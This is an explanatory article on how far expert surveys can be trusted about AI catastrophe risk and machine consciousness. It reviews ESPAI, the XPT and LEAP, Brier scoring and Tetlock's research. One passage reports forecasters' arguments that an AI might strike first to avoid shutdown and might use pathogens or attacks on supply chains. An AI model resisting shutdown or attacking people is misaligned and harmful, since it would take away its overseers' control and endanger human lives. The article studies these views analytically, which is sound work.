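# How reliable are expert opinion surveys on questions where no expert has a track record?

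## What is an expert survey, and why does a track record matter?

An expert survey asks many people who know a subject well the same questions and reports how their answers are spread. The best-known series on the future of artificial intelligence is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 among researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) describes the 2023 round, in which 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

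Suppose a respondent answers 5%. It is hard to see what could show that answer to be right or wrong. The question sets no date, so there is no year by which it can be settled. Humanity's survival would be compatible with 5%, 0.1% or 40%, and if humanity died out, nobody would be left to check the forecast. The respondent also has no track record, meaning a scored history of predictions on questions of the same kind whose answers became known.

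### Surveys, elicitations, tournaments and statements

ESPAI is an opinion survey. Respondents fill in an online form alone, without a briefing or discussion, and AI Impacts estimated that the median respondent took about 16 minutes to finish it. The method's strength is that thousands of people take part. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. The mean is the total of the answers divided by their number, so a minority of very high answers raises it without changing the median. In the 2023 ESPAI, the median probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome from advanced AI was 5% and the mean was 9%.

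A structured expert elicitation uses fewer people than an ordinary survey and takes more of their time. The organisers brief a panel on the evidence and ask for probabilities in a fixed format. In the Delphi technique, they then show the panellists one another's anonymous answers and ask again. Some organisers also set test questions with known answers and give more weight to the panellists who do well on them.

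In a forecasting tournament, organisers score participants on accuracy, and each question has a closing date and a rule for deciding the outcome. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011) describes a tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency, in which five teams set out to predict political and economic events. Generalists who prove accurate on such short-range questions are known as superforecasters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The institute's research director, Ezra Karger, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that the questions included whether humanity would be extinct by 2100, and whether a catastrophe would by then have killed at least a tenth of the world's population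 within five years. Unlike forecasts in a short-range tournament, forecasts on the XPT's longest-range questions cannot be scored this century.

A signed statement differs from a survey. Two open letters about the dangers of AI drew many signatures in 2023, one from the Future of Life Institute and one from the Center for AI Safety. The signatures show that named people publicly endorse a sentence somebody else wrote. They don't give probabilities, and because there is no count of the people who read the text and declined to sign, a list of signatories doesn't show what share of a field agrees.

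### Scoring a forecast

Scoring needs resolved questions, that is, questions whose answers are now known. The usual method comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that weather forecasters could not improve by hedging or by "playing the system". In the form now most common, the scorer takes the stated probability *p* for each question, subtracts *x* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), squares the difference and averages over all *n* questions:

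B = (1/n) × Σ (p − x)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who is certain and wrong every time gets 1. (Brier's original version adds up the squared differences for every possible outcome, so it runs from 0 to 2.) Here are two invented forecasters over four days:

| Day | Rain? | Cautious forecaster | Squared error | Bold forecaster | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
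| Monday | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 100% | 0 |
| Tuesday | No | 70% | 0.49 | 100% | 1 |
| Wednesday | No | 20% | 0.04 | 0% | 0 |
| Thursday | No | 10% | 0.01 | 0% | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.14 | | 0.25 |

Both forecasters leaned the right way on three days out of four. But the bold forecaster's penalty for Tuesday was so large that they scored 0.25, the same as writing 50% every day. Someone who knew only how often it rains and wrote that base rate, 25%, each day would score 0.19. The cautious forecaster did better than that, though only over four days.

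The score also matters for surveys because forecasters do best by stating what they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is *p* but writes *q*, their expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term does not depend on *q*, so the expected penalty is lowest when the first term is zero, which happens only when *q* equals *p*.

Calibration is a narrower measure of how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Brier checked it on 85 rain forecasts. It rained 7% of the time when the forecast chance was below 20%, but only half the time when it was 80% or more. Rain was more frequent after higher forecasts, but the high forecasts were much too high. Good calibration alone is not worth much, because someone who forecasts the long-run average every day is well calibrated but cannot tell a wet day from a dry one. Scorers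 therefore also measure discrimination, which is how far a forecaster gives higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't.

Judging a forecaster's accuracy is much harder for rare events. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 1% and a forecaster always says 5%. By the formula above, the expected extra penalty is (0.05 − 0.01)², or 0.0016 per question. It would take roughly a hundred resolved questions to tell that forecaster from an accurate one with any confidence. A meteorologist can collect that many in a few months, but nobody will ever have that many about human extinction.

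### When expert judgment earns trust

Without scores, we can still ask whether the experts had a fair chance to become good at the task. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein took up that question in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments that showed intuition going wrong, and Klein had spent much of his studying professionals, such as fire commanders, whose intuition works. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed.

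Kahneman and Klein settled on two conditions for developing expertise. The environment has to be regular, with stable links between noticeable cues and what happens next. The person also needs long practice in that environment, with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some had seen enough sick infants to detect a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. Poker also qualifies, despite the luck involved, because skilled players get better at finding favourable bets. Picking individual stocks and forecasting long-term politics do not qualify. Kahneman and Klein treat both, to a good approximation, as "zero-validity" environments, in which there is nothing reliable to learn. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under specifiable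 conditions.

Skill also varies within a single profession. Auditors may be good at judging hard figures such as accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the norm. Professionals often cannot tell where their skill ends, and their confidence is a poor guide to its limits.

AI researchers find out fairly quickly, and repeatedly, whether new training methods work, but they have no comparable experience of how governments, companies and the public will behave over fifty years around machines that outperform people. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting it. Kahneman and Klein wrote about intuition, however, and a researcher might instead reach a probability by careful argument, which can be sound without feedback. The probability's reliability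 would then depend on the argument, which outsiders can examine without counting how many researchers accept it. Researchers are also unlikely to work through a careful argument during a 16-minute questionnaire.

The best evidence on how experts perform when the conditions are not met comes from psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over almost twenty years, he gathered about 28,000 predictions from some 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. CNN Money's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006) puts the number at 82,361, which fits if each question called for three probabilities. Collins describes the method in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Participants divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Once the outcomes were known, Tetlock scored everyone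 on calibration and discrimination.

The average expert did only slightly better than a guesser who gives each outcome one chance in three. A simple rule that predicted more of the same did slightly better than the average expert, and formal statistical models did better still. Participants typically had a doctorate and twelve years of experience, but extra years did not make them more accurate, and neither did answering questions in their own field. Their style of thinking did make a difference. Tetlock borrowed the names "foxes", for people who draw on many ideas and doubt themselves, and "hedgehogs", for people who apply one big idea everywhere. When events surprised them, foxes revised their views by about 59% of the amount that probability theory required, and hedgehogs by 19%.

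Popular accounts overstated the results. CNN Money, for example, concluded that "Experts don't actually exist", but the only real novices in the study, psychology undergraduates at Berkeley, did far worse than the experts and worse than random guessing. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2007), added that Tetlock had made the test too hard for experts and too easy for a random guesser. Tetlock left out the "dumb questions" that any expert gets right, and he sorted the possible answers into sensible ranges, which gave the random guesser knowledge it would otherwise have lacked. This is a fair objection to the comparison with chance, but it does much less to explain why experts lost to a rule that merely extends the recent past. Collins argues that this rule is the proper baseline.

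Tetlock's political experts had excellent credentials, and only scoring their forecasts revealed how inaccurate they were. This doesn't prove that AI researchers forecast as badly, but it is a reason not to accept credentials in place of scores. Weather forecasters, by contrast, are among the best-calibrated professionals anyone has studied, according to Cato Unbound, because they make explicit predictions and soon learn the outcome. Even so, their forecasts beyond about a week are little better than a coin toss.

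### Three ways to lack a track record

Many survey questions lack scores only because the event is decades away. Examples include ESPAI's questions about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) will arrive. HLMI is the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. FAOL is the point at which machines could do the same for every occupation. The XPT question about a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity is another example, since survivors could check the answer. Someone will eventually be able to score these forecasts, but too late for the people who have to act on them now.

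Scoring the same people on nearer questions may not make up for the missing track record. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about a follow-up project with 22 participants, in which a worried group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25% and a sceptical group put it at 0.1%. The organisers looked for questions resolving by 2030 that would bring the two groups closer together. The best one they found would be expected to close the gap by about one percentage point. People who disagree that much about 2100 can apparently agree on most of what will happen before 2030. If so, their scores on near-term questions will not show which side is right about 2100.

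Waiting does not help with extinction questions. In 2101, somebody can score the question "Will humanity be extinct by 2100?" only if the answer is no. In any Brier score they calculate, *x* is therefore 0 and the lowest forecast wins. A person who wrote 0% without thinking would get a perfect score, whatever the real danger had been, so the score no longer favours honest answers. This problem applies to the XPT's extinction questions and the first half of the ESPAI wording. It applies only partly to the second half, "permanent and severe disempowerment", because there might be survivors to see it happen, but they could never confirm that it was permanent. Karger acknowledged that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the published figures may be too high or too low.

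Questions about consciousness are impossible to score even when the forecast date arrives and people are around to check. Suppose a survey asks for the probability that by 2050 some machine will have subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be that machine. In 2050, researchers could inspect the machines and still disagree about the answer, because they have no agreed test for experience in a machine. Parts of ESPAI have a similar difficulty. Respondents also judged how good or bad HLMI would be for humanity in the long run, and they may not agree on what makes an outcome "on balance good".

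In *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the opening chapter of his 2005 book, Tetlock distinguished two kinds of test for good judgment: whether a person's beliefs match the observable world, and whether those beliefs are consistent with each other and change when the evidence does. So far, only the second kind can be applied to beliefs about machine consciousness.

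## What do AI researchers say about the risk of catastrophe?

Pollsters have been asking AI experts about the dangers of advanced AI for more than a decade. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, asking when high-level machine intelligence would arrive and what risks it would bring. Their respondents expected superintelligence to follow less than 30 years after that. Other organisers have since put similar questions to thousands of people, but they have rarely asked about the same outcome over the same period, so many of the percentages that people compare are answers to different questions.

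### ESPAI from 2016 to 2023

Grace and colleagues ran the second round of ESPAI from 12 June to 3 August 2022, with 738 respondents who had published at the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS or ICML. For the third round, from 5 to 24 October 2023, they also invited authors from three more conferences and a journal, and 2,778 people took part. They kept most of the 2016 questions, which lets readers track opinion over time. As of 31 October 2025, AI Impacts had not published the results of the 2024 round, which Grace (2025) described as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. People still quote the 2023 figures, which are now three years old.

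Nearly all respondents in 2023 answered a question about the long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) on humanity. They had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, while the median for "extremely good" fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and stayed there. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean for "extremely bad" fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. ChatGPT appeared and AI risk became front-page news during that period, so publicity doesn't seem to have made researchers more pessimistic.

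AI Impacts also gave each respondent one of three questions about extinction, picked at random. Each question began "What probability do you put on" and included the phrase "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the cause and the time limit.

| Cause | Time limit | Respondents in 2023 | Median | Gave at least 10% |
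|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The median estimate of the risk of disaster from losing control of AI systems was twice the median for AI advances in general, even though losing control is only one way such advances could end in disaster. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves.

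The means were much higher than the medians. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a mean of 16.2% for the question about AI advances with no time limit. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' mean estimate of the risk of extinction within 100 years was 14.4%. About a quarter of ESPAI respondents saw a question with the same time span, but it asked about extinction or severe disempowerment rather than extinction alone. At least half of them answered 5% or less.

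AI Impacts worded the questions broadly because it was interested in any outcome that would effectively end humanity's control of its future, so nobody knows how much of the 5% is for literal extinction. Some respondents mentioned other disasters in their written comments, and Grace sees some evidence that literal extinction makes up only a small part of the total. The answers therefore don't support the claim that AI researchers think there is a 5% chance of human extinction.

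Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes of HLMI more likely than bad ones, though 48% of these optimists still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome. When AI Impacts asked 671 of the survey's respondents how far concerns about future AI risks came from misunderstandings of AI research, 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely".

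Some less extreme harms worried more respondents. When asked about eleven scenarios for the next thirty years, 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% said the same about dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. The answers don't show whether respondents thought these scenarios were especially likely or especially harmful.

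### Other surveys of researchers

Some smaller surveys produced lower figures, or figures of a different kind. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues polled 524 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before. According to Grace and colleagues, these researchers' median probability for an "extremely bad" outcome from HLMI was 2%, compared with 20% for "extremely good" and 27% for "on balance good". In 2022, ESPAI used the same outcome labels and recruited from the same two conferences, but its median for "extremely bad" was 5%. The gap between two such similar surveys is a reason not to read much into differences of a few percentage points.

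In 2022, Michael and colleagues asked 327 researchers who had published at computational linguistics conferences whether it was plausible that decisions made by AI could this century cause a catastrophe "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Of those who answered, 36% agreed and 64% disagreed. The 36% is the share who found such a catastrophe plausible, not an estimate of its probability, and a respondent who put the risk at 2% might have agreed while another who put it at 5% disagreed. In 2023, the polling firm Generation Lab asked 216 computer science professors a vaguer question about how they felt about where "we will land with AI in the end". About 72% were somewhat or extremely optimistic and 17% were pessimistic. An optimistic professor could still have given ESPAI's median answer of 5%.

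*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) also reports whether participants agreed with statements about AI risk. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe. Most of the 111 participants were academic researchers. Field used NeurIPS papers to find most of the people he invited, and he also invited AI safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship. Among participants, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". These add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of participants agreed with both statements. Quoting only one result could make the group look alarmed or dismissive.

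Field's groups differed sharply on the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The safety researchers' average is rough because there were only about ten of them, but it is far below the other two.

According to AI Impacts, O'Donovan and colleagues (2025) had 53% more respondents than the 2023 ESPAI, or about 4,250. AI Impacts considers their recruitment methods weaker than its own.

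### What the XPT added

Participants in the XPT spent much longer on their answers than people filling in a questionnaire. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute describe a four-stage process that ran from June to October 2022. Participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their numbers. The organisers offered prizes for good written reasoning. They could not reward accuracy on questions about 2050 or 2100, so for those they rewarded people for predicting the other participants' answers, a method called reciprocal scoring.

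The outcomes were more precise than ESPAI's. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a world population below 5,000. The median probabilities that AI would cause each were:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
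| Extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters', but 29 people is a small sample. Grace and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10% for the experts' median, so another group of similar experts might well have produced 1% or 8%. The interval for the superforecasters was 0.10% to 0.75%. Even with this uncertainty, the two groups probably disagreed, but it is unclear by how much.

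If the superforecasters expected advanced AI to arrive later than the experts did, that explains only a modest part of the gap between their forecasts. After the tournament, the organisers asked both groups for the chance of extinction by 2100, assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can fully substitute for human labour, arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%, so the experts' median went from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times.

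Hadshar's summary of participants' written reasons covers the rest of the dispute. Sceptics argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, that an AI would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places, and that humans would defend themselves. Worried participants replied that there were many possible means, including engineered pathogens and attacks on supply chains, and that an AI might need to succeed only once. Some thought an AI would have a motive to strike first to avoid being shut down. Much of this is about logistics, defence and politics rather than machine learning.

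Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially change either side's views. The format may be part of the reason, along with the arguments. One participant, commenting below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, recalled feeling no connection with a team of "mostly anonymous usernames" and complained that feedback was slow and everything took more time than expected.

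The experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI, but they also disagreed about the total danger. In the same announcement, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert, across all the fields covered, gave a 6% probability of extinction from any cause by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 1%. The two groups agreed more about what to do. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to avoid existential risks, both gave the largest share to AI, according to Hadshar.

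### Results from 2025 and 2026

The XPT ended a month before ChatGPT's release. More recent opinions come from two panels, both of which include people from outside AI research.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in a three-round Delphi study in late 2025. For each of 24 kinds of risk, the experts divided their probabilities among five levels of severity over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant harm such as more than a million deaths, a financial loss above $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Assuming organisations and governments carried on as they were, the experts' mean probability of a catastrophic result was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest mean was 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%), for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.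 The mean for harm from competitive races between developers or states was 16.6%.

The experts expected precautions to reduce the danger but not remove it. Under what the organisers called pragmatic mitigations, five risks still had a probability above 10%, and all 24 were above 5%. These figures cannot be added to get a total risk because the categories overlap. An AI-assisted bioweapon, for example, could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues also warn that panellists may have had different kinds of harm in mind, perhaps because money was easier to quantify than damage to democracy. A financial loss of $100 billion would be serious, but far less severe than human extinction.

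The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys AI scientists, industry figures, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, was about risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is no more than a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

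The LEAP organisers used the XPT's definition of a catastrophe. Assuming slow AI progress, the median expert put the chance of AI causing one at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. For rapid progress, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one killed a tenth of humanity.

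The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause a smaller disaster, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public gave 35%. However, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in the previous wave, in April and May 2026, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public.

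### Which outcome, and by when?

The word "catastrophe" covers a very wide range of events in these surveys.

| Survey | Outcome | Time span | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | "Extremely bad" effects of HLMI | No date | Median 2% |
| Michael and colleagues, 2022 | Catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | This century | 36% call it plausible |
| XPT, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left because of AI | By 2100 | Median 3% (AI experts), 0.38% (superforecasters) |
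| ESPAI, 2023 | "Extremely bad" long-run effects of HLMI | No date | Median 5% |
| ESPAI, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No date, or 100 years | Medians 5% to 10% |
| Field, 2025 | "Catastrophic risks" in general | No date | 77% say researchers should be concerned |
| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or similar | Five years | Mean of at least 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
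| LEAP, 2026 | More than 10% of humanity dead within five years | By 2100 | Median 2% (slow progress), 10% (rapid progress) |
| LEAP, 2026 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By end of 2050 | Median 62% |

The two most recent panels gave very different forecasts for the years to 2030, but they could both be right because they defined catastrophe differently. The Delphi panel gave most of its risks at least a 10% chance of turning catastrophic, and a loss of $100 billion was enough to count. The LEAP experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% or less, but their threshold was more than 800 million deaths.

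Even specialists sometimes leave out which group gave an estimate when they cite one another. Saeri and colleagues write that forecasters in the XPT put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%, but that figure was the median for 29 AI experts. The median for the 88 superforecasters in the same tournament was 0.38%.

The XPT and LEAP forecasts of a catastrophe by 2100 are easier to compare because they used the same threshold. In 2022 the AI experts in the XPT gave a median of 12%, without assuming anything about the speed of progress. In 2026 the LEAP experts gave 10%, even on the assumption that progress would be rapid and after AI had advanced a great deal since the XPT. This is weak evidence about how opinion has changed, since the panels had different members and the XPT had only 30 AI experts, but it doesn't support the idea that experts have become steadily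 more alarmed.

### How far apart are the individual answers?

Individual answers vary widely around every median in the table. In the 2023 ESPAI, 42% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI below 5%, 20% put it at 5% or more but below 10%, and 38% put it at 10% or higher. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the median but does not by itself narrow the range of answers. AI Impacts accepts that predictions on many questions vary so much that respondents must be fairly inaccurate on average, though their combined judgment could still be good.

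Researchers with similar credentials also give very different estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists their public estimates of the risk as 10–20% for Hinton, 20% for Bengio and below 0.01% for LeCun. People don't always mean the same thing by "doom", but only an unusual difference in definitions could explain a gap of at least a thousandfold.

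The XPT organisers gave everyone the same definition, but their answers ranged even more widely. Among superforecasters who gave a nonzero probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100, the highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest. Most of the AI experts' answers fell between one in a thousand and near certainty.

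## What do experts say about consciousness in machines?

Researchers have surveyed expert opinion on machine consciousness less often than opinion on AI risk, and usually with fewer people. They mostly ask about subjective experience, which is distinct from behaviour. A chatbot could fluently describe feelings it doesn't have, and a machine might conceivably have experiences without being able to describe them. The respondents have included neuroscientists, philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters, who bring very different knowledge to the question.

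### Consciousness researchers and philosophers

*An academic survey on theoretical foundations, common assumptions and the current state* (Francken, Beerendonk and colleagues, 2022) is a better source on opinions about machines than the informal internet survey of consciousness science by Michel and colleagues in 2018, which concentrated on funding and jobs. Francken and colleagues questioned people at the 2018 and 2019 meetings of the field's main interdisciplinary association and analysed the answers of 166 attendees who studied consciousness, about 39% of them graduate students.

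When asked whether machines could have consciousness, 67.1% of respondents answered "definitely yes" or "probably yes". The rest chose the middle of the five-point scale or one of the two negative answers. This result fell short of the 75% that Francken and colleagues had set as their threshold for consensus. Only one of their eleven general questions passed it. On that question, 89.6% thought that a scientist who had studied colour vision from inside a black-and-white room would learn something new on first seeing colour.

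Francken and colleagues told respondents to think about conscious content, meaning "what one is conscious of, when one is conscious", but did not give them a full definition of consciousness. That suits experiments on human perception, where everyone accepts that the volunteer is conscious of something, but it is poorly suited to machines, because people dispute whether machines are conscious of anything.

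In 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released, PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, asked philosophers "for which groups are some members conscious?" and listed ten groups, from adult humans to particles. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 1,092 philosophers answered. For current AI systems, 3.39% accepted or leaned towards consciousness and 82.42% rejected it or leaned against it. For future AI systems, 39.19% were in favour, 26.83% were against, and about a third took neither side. The share in favour was slightly higher for future AI systems than for flies (34.52%).

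Forecasters had expected philosophers to be more open to the idea. Pablo (2019), in *PhilPapers survey mini-series*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus to predict the share of philosophers who would accept consciousness in future AI. The combined forecast of 59 people was 52.7%, more than 13 percentage points too high.

### AI researchers and the American public

The largest of these surveys to ask for probabilities comes from Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. In May 2024 they questioned 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues and a nationally representative sample of 825 US adults. By subjective experience they meant experiencing the world "from a single point of view", through perceptions and through feelings such as pleasure and pain. These were the probabilities that an AI system with subjective experience would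 exist:

| Date | AI researchers, median | AI researchers, mean | US adults, median | US adults, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already in 2024 | 1% | 12% | 5% | 16% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 34% | 30% | 36% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 61% | 60% | 58% |

At least half of the researchers put the chance for 2024 at 1% or less, but their mean was twelve times their median, so a minority must have thought it quite likely that such a system already existed. For 2100 the mean was below the median, because some researchers still gave very low probabilities. Other respondents instead named the year by which the chance would reach a given level. The median year for a 50% chance was 2050 among both researchers and the public.

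People now quote the surveys of philosophers and AI researchers side by side. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites the philosophers' 3.39% and the AI researchers' 1% as reasons to doubt that present systems are conscious. But the 3.39% is a share of people, while the 1% is a probability. Neither group had seen the systems of 2026 either, since the philosophers were judging the AI of 2020 and the researchers the AI of 2024.

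Two more recent surveys of the public produced very different figures. Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) reports that about 17% of 1,344 US adults surveyed in November 2026 thought some current AIs were sentient, about the same as the 18% in 2021. This is compatible with the public's median of 5% in the table, since the median person can be doubtful even if a sixth of people think some AIs are sentient. University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* reports that two-thirds of the people surveyed attributed "some degree of consciousness" to tools like ChatGPT, though some of them may have meant only a very small degree.

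### Possible in principle, coming soon, or already here?

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked the same 67 people several versions of the question in February and March 2025. The participants were 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, 7 professional forecasters, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad defined a "digital mind" as any computer system capable of subjective experience, including a simulated brain. They told participants to count only systems with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare, which excluded machines that could feel no more than an insect.

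| Statement | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Digital minds are possible in principle | 90% |
| Someone will create one at some point | 73% |
| One will exist by 2100 | 65% |
| One will exist by 2050 | 50% |
| One will exist by 2040 | 40% |
| One will exist by 2030 | 20% |
| One will exist by 2025 | 4.5% |

A headline writer could take either 90% or 4.5% from this table as the experts' view of conscious machines. Both figures are accurate, but they come from different questions.

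Whether digital minds are possible in principle depends on what consciousness is. Someone who is certain that they are impossible has to answer 0% in every row of the table, but being certain that they are possible is compatible with expecting nobody to build one for a thousand years.

A forecast for a particular date also depends on technology, regulation, what people choose to build and whether civilisation survives. The barrier Caviola and Saad's participants mentioned most often was a catastrophe, such as human extinction or loss of control over AI, before anyone created a digital mind. Two people with the same theory of consciousness and the same expectations about technology could therefore give different figures for 2100 because one worries more about AI risk.

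Saying whether a conscious machine exists now requires no forecast, but it is hard to decide what would count as evidence that an existing system has experiences. Dreksler and colleagues asked researchers and the public how likely it is that people could tell if an AI system had subjective experience, and the median answer in both groups was 60%.

Even the organisers of surveys can blur these questions. Francken and colleagues asked whether machines *could* have consciousness, but at one point they describe the two-thirds who said yes as believing that this "is or will be the case". Some of those respondents may have thought machine consciousness was possible but unlikely ever to happen. The PhilPapers question was whether some future AI systems are conscious, which sounds more like a prediction. The gap between the consciousness researchers' 67% and the philosophers' 39% may come partly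 from this difference in the questions, so it does not show that scientists are more open to machine consciousness than philosophers are.

Caviola and Saad's overall medians also don't show the differences between kinds of specialist. The median estimate of the chance of a digital mind by 2040 was 50.5% among digital minds researchers, 50% among AI specialists, 35% among philosophers, scientists and other academics, and 15% among forecasters. Only seven forecasters took part, so their figure is very rough. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contained too many people who consider digital minds likely or important.

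### How the answer depends on the theory

Much of the disagreement is about whether consciousness depends on how a system is organised or on what it is made of. Functionalists hold that it depends on organisation, so a computer with the right organisation would be conscious. Some of Caviola and Saad's participants defended this view with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with electronic parts that do exactly the same job. The person goes on thinking and talking as before. If experience required living tissue, it would have to fade or vanish along the way without the person noticing. Defenders of the argument find that hard to believe.

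The argument assumes that electronic parts could do everything relevant that neurons do, and people who think biology is essential can reject that assumption. Other participants thought that a living body or brain might be necessary, or that a theory nobody has thought of yet might rule out digital minds. Philosophers are also divided. In the PhilPapers survey, functionalism was the most popular of five positions on consciousness, but only 33% accepted or leaned towards it. Dualism, the view that consciousness is something beyond the physical, came second with 22%.

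Scientific theories are more specific about what a conscious system needs. Francken and colleagues asked respondents which of ten theories they found promising. The table lists the main ones.

| Theory | What makes a system conscious | What follows for machines | Found it promising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive processing | It predicts its own sensory input and corrects the errors | Possible on some versions; others also require a living body | 61% |
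| Global workspace | It broadcasts selected information to many specialised parts | Possible with the right software design | 58% |
| Higher-order | It represents its own mental states | Possible if it monitors itself in the right way | 54% |
| Integrated information | Its physical parts act on one another as a unified whole | Depends on the hardware, not just the program | 45% |
| Local recurrency | Signals loop back through its sensory processing | Possible with suitable feedback loops | 39% |
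| Sensorimotor | It skilfully explores its surroundings through movement and the senses | Probably needs a body, or something like one | 34% |
| Quantum | Certain quantum processes take place in it | Ordinary computing is not enough | 14% |

The percentages add up to far more than 100 because most respondents found several theories promising. Francken and colleagues did not define "promising", and predictive processing came first even though it was not yet a developed theory of consciousness. Integrated information theory is especially divisive, and some opponents called it pseudoscience in an open letter.

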